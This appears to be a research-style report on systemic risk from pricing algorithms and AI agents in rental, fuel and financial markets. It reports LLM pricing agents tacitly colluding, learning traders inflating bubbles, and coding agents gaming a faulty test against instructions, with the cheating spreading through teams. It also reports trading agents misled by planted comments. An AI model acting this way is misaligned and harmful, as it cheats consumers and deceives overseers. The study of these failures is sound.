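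The researchers gave the agents one of two sets of instructions and ran each version 21 times. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first repeated that they should avoid anything that undermined profitability, while the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither version mentioned cooperation, so a manager could write the more harmful one without intending to collude.

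Fish and colleagues also tested whether the aim of avoiding price wars affected the agents' choices. They went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of an effect than the notes alone, but avoiding price wars probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

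The August 2026 version of the study reports that the main results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2. In a different simulation, where firms sell several products and choose quantities instead of prices, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models divided the market among themselves.

These are still small artificial markets, but Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

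### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

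In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors reported that adopting the software raised margins (the difference between a station's price and its costs) by 9% at stations with competitors, but did not raise them at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

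If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but not necessarily because the programs learned to punish price cuts. If a rival once took a day to match a price cut and now takes ten minutes, the cut attracts few extra customers, even if both programs follow fixed rules. Two competing stations might also have used the same software supplier. The study inferred adoption from prices and did not examine the programs, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

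### What RealPage's software did to rents

Estimates of RealPage's effect on rents vary widely. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) estimates that coordination raised rents by about $25 per apartment per month. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged if they had set rents independently, which nobody can observe.

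Higher rents also do not prove coordination, because a program that forecasts demand well may raise rents when apartments are scarce. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that the software makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower them in a downturn. An estimate based only on boom years could therefore overstate the long-run cost to tenants.

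### Where the cases against RealPage stand

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. The department settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing. The main terms restrict the data and design of its software.

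| Alleged practice | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents from competitors' private data | Only the landlord's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on competitors' recent leases | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Modelling local markets with private data | Nothing narrower than a state in current models, or the whole country in new ones |
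| Allowing rents above the ceiling but not below the floor | Equal flexibility in both directions, within limits the landlord sets |
| Pushing landlords to accept recommendations automatically | No requirement or incentive to accept, and each landlord sets its own conditions |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four.

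*Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit, so it continues. Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements in that case. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

Critics quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The settlement stops landlords from pooling current private data, but many competitors can still use the same model. It also would not prevent the kind of coordination that Calvano and colleagues found, because their programs needed only their rivals' past prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that antitrust authorities could test suspect programs in simulated markets, although a program's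 behaviour might depend on which rival it had learned with.

### How $25 a month becomes billions

Suppose software adds $25 a month to the rent of 3 million apartments. Each household pays an extra $300 a year, or $900 million in total. Over seven years, roughly the period covered by the renters' settlements, that comes to $2,100 per apartment and $6.3 billion in total.

The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website. Divided among 3 million apartments, that would be about $120 each before legal fees, or less than five months of the assumed overcharge. This does not show that the settlement was too small, because the parties disagreed about whether there was any overcharge. Such claims need a class action because few tenants would hire a lawyer to recover $2,100.

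Most of this $6.3 billion would be a transfer from tenants to landlords, not a loss to the economy as a whole. The economy loses when apartments stay empty and when higher rents make people live farther from work or share a home. A transfer can still be unjust, particularly when the people who pay are poorer than those who receive the money.

Small overcharges to many tenants would not usually be a systemic harm in the sense that the market stops working, because people could still find and rent apartments. The case for calling them systemic is stronger where nearly all landlords in a city use the same software, since tenants could then no longer count on competition to hold rents down. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. That is a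 large share, but tenants would still have many other landlords to choose from.

Overcharges could also contribute to a later crisis by reducing households' savings. A family that can save $50 a month needs a year to put aside $600 for emergencies, and two years if its rent rises by $25. If many families had smaller reserves, a recession would probably lead to more missed payments. No study has shown that pricing software has had this effect. A landlord's own tests would be unlikely to reveal it, because the landlord would count the extra $25 as evidence that the software worked.

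## AI agents built on a few language models

Most of the programs described so far do one job, such as setting a rent or disconnecting a power line. A language model can read news, write software, advise an investor and place an order, so one model can influence decisions in many firms at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites estimates that three suppliers received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025, and that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Agents do not yet control much money, so almost all the evidence on what happens when many of them share so few models comes from simulations and laboratory experiments.

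### What agents do in finance

Financial firms use AI mostly for internal work. In the survey behind Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond were process automation (79%) and data visualisation (75%), and four of the top five uses were back-office functions. Agents are less common than AI in general. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. Deloitte's *State of AI financial services* also reports that 21% of firms made at least moderate use of agents. In the same report, 71% planned to deploy them within two years, while 23% had a mature system for governing them.

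The known examples are mostly low-risk. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes NatWest testing agents that investigate customer complaints and JPMorgan using agents for back-office work. A mistake in such work can delay a refund but does not move share prices. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) does list live uses in payments and capital markets, but Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, wrote in late November that AI-driven investing was not yet a major share of market activity.

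Private investors may be ahead of the firms in using AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then places the order still makes the decision, but thousands of people could receive similar advice at the same time. All these surveys count firms or people, not money, so they don't measure how much trading AI already influences.

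### Stronger models that trade more alike

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models trade alike for reasons other than recognizing that a share is mispriced. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, all sensible traders buy it, and their buying brings the price closer to the share's value. The researchers wanted to measure the similarity that remained after removing this response.

The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then estimated how strongly each model usually responded to the gap and subtracted that response from its answers, leaving a remainder. Suppose one model would normally buy 10 shares for a given gap but buys 12, and another would normally buy 6 but buys 9. Their remainders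 are 2 and 3 shares. If the two models usually depart in the same direction as each other across scenarios, their remainders are correlated.

Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the correlation was higher for pairs with better average scores on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, whereas Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors.

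The correlation floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). By the formula for correlated errors, these models would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones, however many were used.

The trend is less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect nearly a third of the data. Weak models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their measured correlation even if their underlying tendencies were the same. Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models of late 2026.

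The correlated remainder includes every response to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Some of those responses may be sensible, so the correlation is not necessarily a shared mistake. Ross and colleagues needed a market to find out whether the similarity does any harm.

### A simulated market with good and bad information

Their market had a single asset, whose value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, agents built on one family of models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price changed by the same rule in each of 100 rounds:

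new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / N

N is the number of traders, and δ sets how far a given imbalance moves the price. The main measure was tracking error, the average distance between price and value.

Replacing noise traders with agents steadily reduced the tracking error for all three models tested. With only agents trading, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weakest of the three on general tests, kept the price closest to the value because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between the two. The agents' similar behaviour did no harm here because they were all reacting to accurate information.

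The researchers then had every agent read eight misleading comments in each round. The comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agent to trade on a lower figure. For example, if the displayed value is 120, the comments imply that the asset is worth only about 92 to 96. An agent that believes them will sell at a price of 100, even though the asset is worth 20 more than that.

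When all the traders were agents, the tracking error rose to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of those from a Gemini model pushed the price towards the value, compared with all of them when the commentary was neutral.

This is good evidence that a shared source of false information can turn useful traders into harmful ones, but weak evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because all the agents in a run had both the same model and the same comments. Ross and colleagues did not test a mix of models on the same comments, or one model on different comments. Human traders who trusted eight unanimous reports would probably make the same mistake.

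The test was also severe because it included nobody who could check the comments, find them false and profit by correcting the price, as someone in a real market might. The researchers ran each condition only five times in the first test and three times in the second. The results support the mechanism, but they are too limited for an estimate of how large the effect would be in a market with many assets and investors who adapt.

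### Agents that ignored the crowd

Herding means copying others instead of acting on one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether agents herd by repeating a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, with four language models in place of the original 32 London finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

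In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. The first purchase raises the price from 50 to 70. A second trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 50 and sell, while one with a good signal should value it at about 84 and buy.

In the second version, the price reacts slowly because the market maker who sets it suspects that most trades are random. Two purchases raise it only to about 58. But a trader with a signal knows that the earlier buyers almost certainly had signals too. Even with a bad signal, the trader should value the asset at about 69, so the profitable choice is to herd and buy.

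| Decisions that followed the trader's own signal | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Price reacts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Price reacts slowly | 51% | 97% |

The agents did not herd in either version. In the first, they made the same trade regardless of their signal about 9% of the time, but those trades always went against the majority.

Hansen and Lee suggest that greater use of AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But the agents avoided herding partly because they wrongly ignored what earlier trades implied. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset at 70 or 30, based on their own signal alone. One agent with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and so bought at 15.52, although the last four traders had all sold.

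This habit lowered the agents' payoffs when herding would have been more profitable. Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding was, in theory, the best choice. With this advice, the agents in the second version herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Asking agents to act as profit-maximising professionals, without this advice, changed little. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might still teach them to herd, because it would have a reason to give them such advice.

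Another variation produced a common-cause failure without the agents copying one another. Hansen and Lee labelled good signals red and bad ones green, the reverse of the usual association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade every time, despite clear instructions about what the colours meant. The reversal barely changed the behaviour of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better models may avoid this error.

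The experiment does not refute the concern about similar models. Each agent received a separate signal, whereas agents in a real market may all read the same news. The experiment also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may be more influenced by other traders.

### Risk rules that sell at the same time

Agents can also sell at the same time because of the risk rules placed on their trading. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a wealth-management industry in which each client's agent forms opinions about 20 large US shares and then applies an automatic risk check. These agents follow simple rules and are not language models. Half of them try to keep the volatility of a client's portfolio below a target, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. The simulation combines real share returns from 1990 to 2022 with the price effects of the agents'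 own trades.

Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, their trades would make the whole market fall by more than 0.62% in only 1% of five-day periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It was roughly half to two thirds as high for advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days. The agents barely changed the market's overall volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so someone who monitored only volatility would miss the added risk.

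Having clients rely on fewer model providers did not increase these falls. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar opinions mostly lead agents to crowd into particular shares. The risk checks, however, move money out of shares altogether, and they all respond to the same rise in volatility.

A simplified example shows why different settings help. Suppose 100 clients each hold up to 100 in shares and aim for 20% volatility. If market volatility rises from 20% to 25%, each client must cut its holding to 80, so together they sell 2,000. If their targets are instead spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the same rise makes them sell only 1,375, because the more cautious clients have already sold some shares. Kohli also varied how quickly the rules reacted, which spreads the remaining sales over more days.

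The table shows the effect of each change when agents manage 5% of the market.

| Change to the simulated agents | Effect on the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Large random variations in agents' opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% |
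| The last three changes together | −63% |

The best remedy depended on the rule. Varying the settings worked well for volatility targets but had little effect on rules triggered by losses, probably because clients with different portfolios already reached their loss limits at different times. Selling more slowly worked better for those rules. None of the three successful changes measurably reduced clients' risk-adjusted returns.

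#### How the calibration limits the result

The 63% reduction depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check against real agents. Kohli chose the share of the market that agents manage and the proportion that use each risk rule. Kohli took the figure for how closely different models agree from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent on that point. The reduction stayed between 59% and 70% across 14 variations, but all of them kept the same basic design.

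That design also helps explain why the choice of provider mattered so little. The risk rules are the same whichever model a client uses, and opinions mainly affect which shares a client holds. If a language model decided when to leave the market, one provider's clients might all leave together. Kohli's test of false information gives some evidence for this. A burst of false pessimism caused a fall of 1.05% when it affected a provider with about 80% of clients, but 0.19% when it affected one with 10%.

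The model represents other investors only as a formula for how far trades move prices. In one of Kohli's additional tests, buyers withdrew more sharply as volatility rose. One of three simulated markets then collapsed without the remedies, while all three survived with them. A lack of buyers best explains the depth of the May 2010 crash, so reducing other investors to a formula could matter as much as any of the agents' settings.

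Kohli also simulated past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 crash slightly shallower, because in 2008 they sold early and bought back before the lowest point. In this model, the danger is therefore greatest in a fast crash.

### Traders that learn to exploit predictable investors

Kohli's simulation leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Recent work by the economists Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein and their co-author Ji centres on such traders. Goldstein (2026) summarises their earlier simulations, in which Q-learning programs, like those in the pricing experiments, learned to trade less aggressively against one another and so made higher profits than they would have under competition. They learned this by responding to one another's trades when prices were fairly predictable, and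 through a bias in how they learned when prices were noisy.

In the newer study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs can plan, which means they choose a trade partly for its effect on later prices. The study describes a market with a few well-informed speculators and many positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price, have limited resources.

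Suppose a share is worth 100. Speculators buy together and raise its price to 110. Feedback investors then push the price to 125, and the speculators sell to them before it falls back. Without those investors, the speculators' own sales would push the price down and leave them with little or no profit. Speculators can also do the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price after others have sold.

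This kind of cooperation is hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator gains by selling before the rest. While the price is still close to 100, the others can do little to punish someone who breaks the pattern. Even so, when feedback trading was strong, the simulated speculators learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long and colleagues with showing that rational speculators can amplify the trades of feedback investors. The newer finding is that programs can discover such a strategy by trial and error. These were purpose-built learning programs in an artificial market, so the result doesn't show that language models would do the same. Goldstein also notes that data on real AI traders are too limited for a direct test.

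If such planners existed, risk rules like those in Kohli's model would be an obvious target because they sell predictably after bad news. Traders exploited portfolio insurers in 1987 for the same reason. Planners might therefore make the price falls in Kohli's model larger, whereas well-funded arbitrageurs might make them smaller. Neither study tests planners and risk rules together.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

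Outside finance, agents often share their work, which makes copying easier to test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents working on programming problems. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

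Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told lone agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated despite an explicit ban. The acceptance rule apparently weakened the ban.

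Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from an honest teammate worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the example had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

The effect also carried over to new work in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect did not carry over to a new conversation.

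To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. The code had no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

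That last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because after the first round Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail, which alone raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks followed the rule.

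Whether cheating spread also depended on the model. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The choice of model could therefore determine whether cheating spreads through a team, even though it made little difference in Kohli's market.

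### Similar reasoning, copying and shared triggers

Agents can act alike because they reason similarly, because they copy one another, or because the same event triggers the same rule in all of them. One way to distinguish these causes is to ask whether the agents would still act alike if they could not see what the others did.

| Reason for acting alike | If agents could not see one another | Most promising remedy |
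|---|---|---|
| Similar reasoning | It would continue | Independent information, and models that make different mistakes |
| Copying | It would stop | Keeping bad examples out of shared records, and early warnings |
| Shared triggers | It would continue | Different settings and slower responses |

Each experiment focused on one cause and largely excluded the others. Ross and colleagues questioned their seven models separately, so copying could not explain the correlation. Hansen and Lee gave agents independent signals, which removed the shared information that caused the harm in Ross and colleagues' market. Kohli imposed the risk rules directly. The results are therefore compatible, even though they seem to conflict on whether agents will act together.

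Hansen and Lee's agents ignored other traders, while most of Vaid's agents copied their teammates. These results are the hardest to reconcile, but the experiments used different models and also differed in what copying required. Hansen and Lee's agents had to work out what earlier trades implied about an asset's value, whereas Vaid's could reuse a teammate's ready-made cheat for a problem that honest code could not solve. Agents in both experiments also responded strongly to explicit cues, whether an accepted label or a statement that herding was the best choice. Agents may therefore be poor at drawing conclusions from what others do but quick to follow them when something in their instructions or records suggests approval.

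The causes also affect different parts of the feedback formula, T = S/(1 − k). Similar reasoning mainly increases the initial shock S, because many agents make the same mistake at once. Copying raises k, because each action leads to more of the same. Shared triggers can do both. In Kohli's simulations, they mostly increased S, because many clients' rules reacted to the same outside event. The estimated feedback between agents added almost nothing to forecasts of large falls. If false news made agents sell enough to lower prices by 1%, feedback with a k of 0.2 would increase the fall to 1.25%. If agents also copied one another's sales and k rose to 0.6, the fall would be 2.5%.

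Using several model suppliers protects mainly against a fault that affects only one of them. It protects less against false news that misleads every model, and not at all against identical risk rules. Of these experiments, Vaid's is the closest to what agents in finance do today, which is largely internal work, including writing software. A forbidden shortcut that spreads through a bank's code is therefore a more immediate risk than a crash caused by AI traders, and a bank that tested each agent alone might miss it.

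## Supervising the population of models as well as each model

Suppose 50 funds each use an AI agent to manage their shares, and a regulator asks whether each agent could sell its fund's holdings in a day without moving prices much. Each fund would need to sell about 2% of a normal day's trading volume, so all 50 pass. But each test assumes that the other 49 funds are not selling. If the same news led every agent to sell, their orders would add up to about a normal day's entire volume. The 50 test reports would not show how likely this is, even if the regulator compared them, because each fund chose its own scenarios and tested its agent alone.

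Macroprudential supervisors, who oversee the stability of the whole financial system, look for such overlaps by collecting information that no single firm has. For example, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that a small number of hedge funds were using a lot of borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. A regulator can see this only by comparing many funds. Some macroprudential tools also act on many firms at once. In normal times, British banks must hold extra capital called the countercyclical buffer, which the Bank can release in a crisis so that they keep lending. Value-at-risk limits work the opposite way, since they let banks take more risk in calm years.

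### Two legal approaches to systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, based partly on how many businesses use it.

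However, the Act always treats systemic risk as a property of a single model. If ten lenders used ten different models with the same blind spot, none would pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense. A small credit model that every lender in a country used wouldn't either, because it has only one purpose. The Act puts credit scoring in a separate "high-risk" category, but the duties for that category also apply to each system individually.

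Financial rules select technology suppliers for oversight by how much institutions depend on them rather than by how capable their technology is. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European financial authorities designate suppliers as critical based on how much damage a supplier's failure would do, which institutions rely on it and how easily they could replace it. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using one.

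In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then set rules for that supplier directly. In July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting this regime into operation.

The supplier rules come closer to supervising a population of models, but they mainly address whether a service keeps working and stays secure. A supplier could have no outages while its model gave a hundred banks the same bad advice. Neither approach clearly requires anyone to check whether different firms' decisions go wrong together.

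### What officials proposed in 2026

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about bank runs in a speech in Milan on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that customers' agents could move deposits automatically when they detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that even legitimate agents could act quickly enough to overwhelm traditional safeguards.

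A bank can fail just because its customers withdraw money too quickly. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and can raise another 4 an hour by borrowing against its other assets. It can pay customers who withdraw 40 over ten hours, but if they withdraw 40 in one hour, it has only 24 and fails, even though its other assets are worth as much as before. Deposit insurance gives most small savers little reason to withdraw their money from a weak bank, but it would not stop an agent that moves money to earn more interest.

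Banking Dive reports that Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, told regulators in June that AI agents could have shortened the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank from hours to seconds. That is a worst case, and *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and customers' inertia as reasons not to expect such runs soon. Barr said large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. He proposed checking the customer's consent to specific actions and placing technical limits on what agents can do, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026) reports. Consent checks would stop unauthorised transfers, but not a run in which thousands of customers had given permission. Limits on the speed or size of transfers would be more useful against such a run, although customers who expected them might withdraw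 their money earlier.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, was more immediately worried about cyberattacks. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), she urged authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She also suggested important firms might need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly from blank machines. A takeover arrangement would work well if an attack disabled one bank, but much less well if the rescuing bank ran the same faulty software, as many companies did in the CrowdStrike outage.

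Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The record of existing halts suggests that a pause helps most when prices are wrong and least when investors are reacting to a real loss. If AI agents were doing much of the buying, a switch that stopped only them would leave the remaining sellers short of buyers, as in May 2010.

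Breeden also wanted more use of stress simulations with several rounds, in which firms learn how others acted and then respond. These could reveal feedback that separate tests miss. For the same reason, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are working on the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will use a simulated market to compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026, the project was still under way and the BIS had announced no findings.

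The European Central Bank published a paper on shared AI suppliers on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that institutions could face the same risks even when they used AI for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another bank might use one to assess borrowers, but an outage at their shared supplier would interrupt both. It recommended better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities.

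The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation in June on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Board cannot make binding rules, so any effect will depend on national regulators.

### Why a shared model might need limits in advance

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a detailed theoretical case for preventing shared dependence instead of just monitoring it. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, model a large number of agents that share one language model. Each agent's own errors cause an average loss of 0.15. In 3% of periods, a shared fault, such as a bad update, causes every agent an additional loss of 1. The average loss per agent is therefore 0.18.

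Financial supervisors care more about bad periods than average ones, so Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 5% of periods. Let μ be the average cost of an agent's own errors, M the cost of the shared fault, p its probability and w the share of periods that count as worst. If p is no larger than w, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large population is:

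μ + M × p/w = 0.15 + 1 × 0.03/0.05 = 0.75

Without the shared fault, the expected shortfall would approach 0.15. The shared fault adds the other 0.6, which is another form of the correlation floor. This is why Nagaraj and Lee describe a shared model as an exposure that firms cannot diversify away.

Faults can also spread from agent to agent, for example through shared passwords or tools. If each agent connects to c others on average, and a fault crosses each connection with probability q, the branching ratio is β = c × q. It plays the same role as k in the feedback formula. With eight connections and a 10% chance of transmission, β is 0.8, and a single fault reaches an average of five agents including the first, however large the population. Above a threshold of 1, a fault can reach a large share S of all agents:

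S = 1 − e^(−βS)

If the chance of transmission rises to 25%, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents. Dividing the population into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 20% of all agents, but an attacker who broke into all four groups could still reach 80%.

Nagaraj and Lee favour acting in advance because detecting a mistake does not undo an irreversible action, such as an irrevocable payment. The remaining options are to deny agents the power to take such actions, or to reduce the number of agents exposed to the same fault. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. In their simulated network of 200 firms, requiring a minimum level of prevention reduced expected harm by 39%.

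Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters behind all these results to illustrate how the model works. They call estimating real values a central unsolved problem, partly because there may have been no more than one failure of this kind. The model therefore shows that a shared fault would not average out, but not how likely such a fault is or how much harm it would do. The pessimistic conclusion about detection also depends on the assumption that nobody can review an irreversible action in time. A bank that held large payments for an hour could stop some of them, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that prevention would then be less essential.

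### Whether more suppliers would reduce the risk

Using more suppliers is one way to limit dependence on a single model, but in Kohli's simulations of wealth management, switching to ten equal suppliers made no measurable difference to the size of market falls. This is compatible with the result that supports limiting dependence, because the models behind the two results contain different faults.

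Extending Nagaraj and Lee's example shows when having more suppliers helps. Suppose the agents are divided equally among several suppliers, each with an independent 3% chance of a fault that affects only its own customers.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one has a fault | Average loss in the worst 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.32 |

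The average loss over all periods remains 0.18. As with operating systems, more variety makes failures more frequent but smaller. Moving from one supplier to two helps only a little by this measure, because a fault at either still affects half the agents.

If the fault is instead a false news report that misleads every supplier's model, the average loss in the worst periods is 0.75 with ten suppliers, the same as with one. Shared risk rules, like those in Kohli's main simulations, have a similar effect. Real suppliers probably fall between these extremes, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies also share errors.

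Nagaraj and Lee show that using different models is not always enough. In another version of their model, agents share no fault but respond to one another. Each agent passes on 10% of the average loss among the others in normal periods and 60% in the 3% of periods when markets are under stress. With this feedback, an average loss of 0.15 becomes 0.15/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.17, in normal periods and 0.15/(1 − 0.6), or 0.375, under stress. The agents do badly together because they all become more responsive at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee call this increase in responsiveness a conjecture, and it needs testing before regulators rely on it.

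The evidence therefore supports using a range of suppliers to protect against an outage, a bad update or an attack that works on only one model. It gives much less support to diversity as a general remedy for agents that trade alike. A strict cap on each supplier's share could also push some firms towards less accurate or less secure models. Requiring firms to show that they can move essential work to another supplier would probably cost less, provided they do not all plan to move to the same one.

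### Auditing many firms' systems together

A population-level correlation audit would measure the overlap directly. A regulator would give many firms' systems the same scenarios, record their decisions, and check how far their failures coincided, perhaps with Bommasani and colleagues' measure. If 30 of the 50 funds' agents sold everything after the same false report, the regulator would learn that the likely sales were 60% of a day's volume, not 2%. No fund could find this out alone, because it cannot test its competitors' agents.

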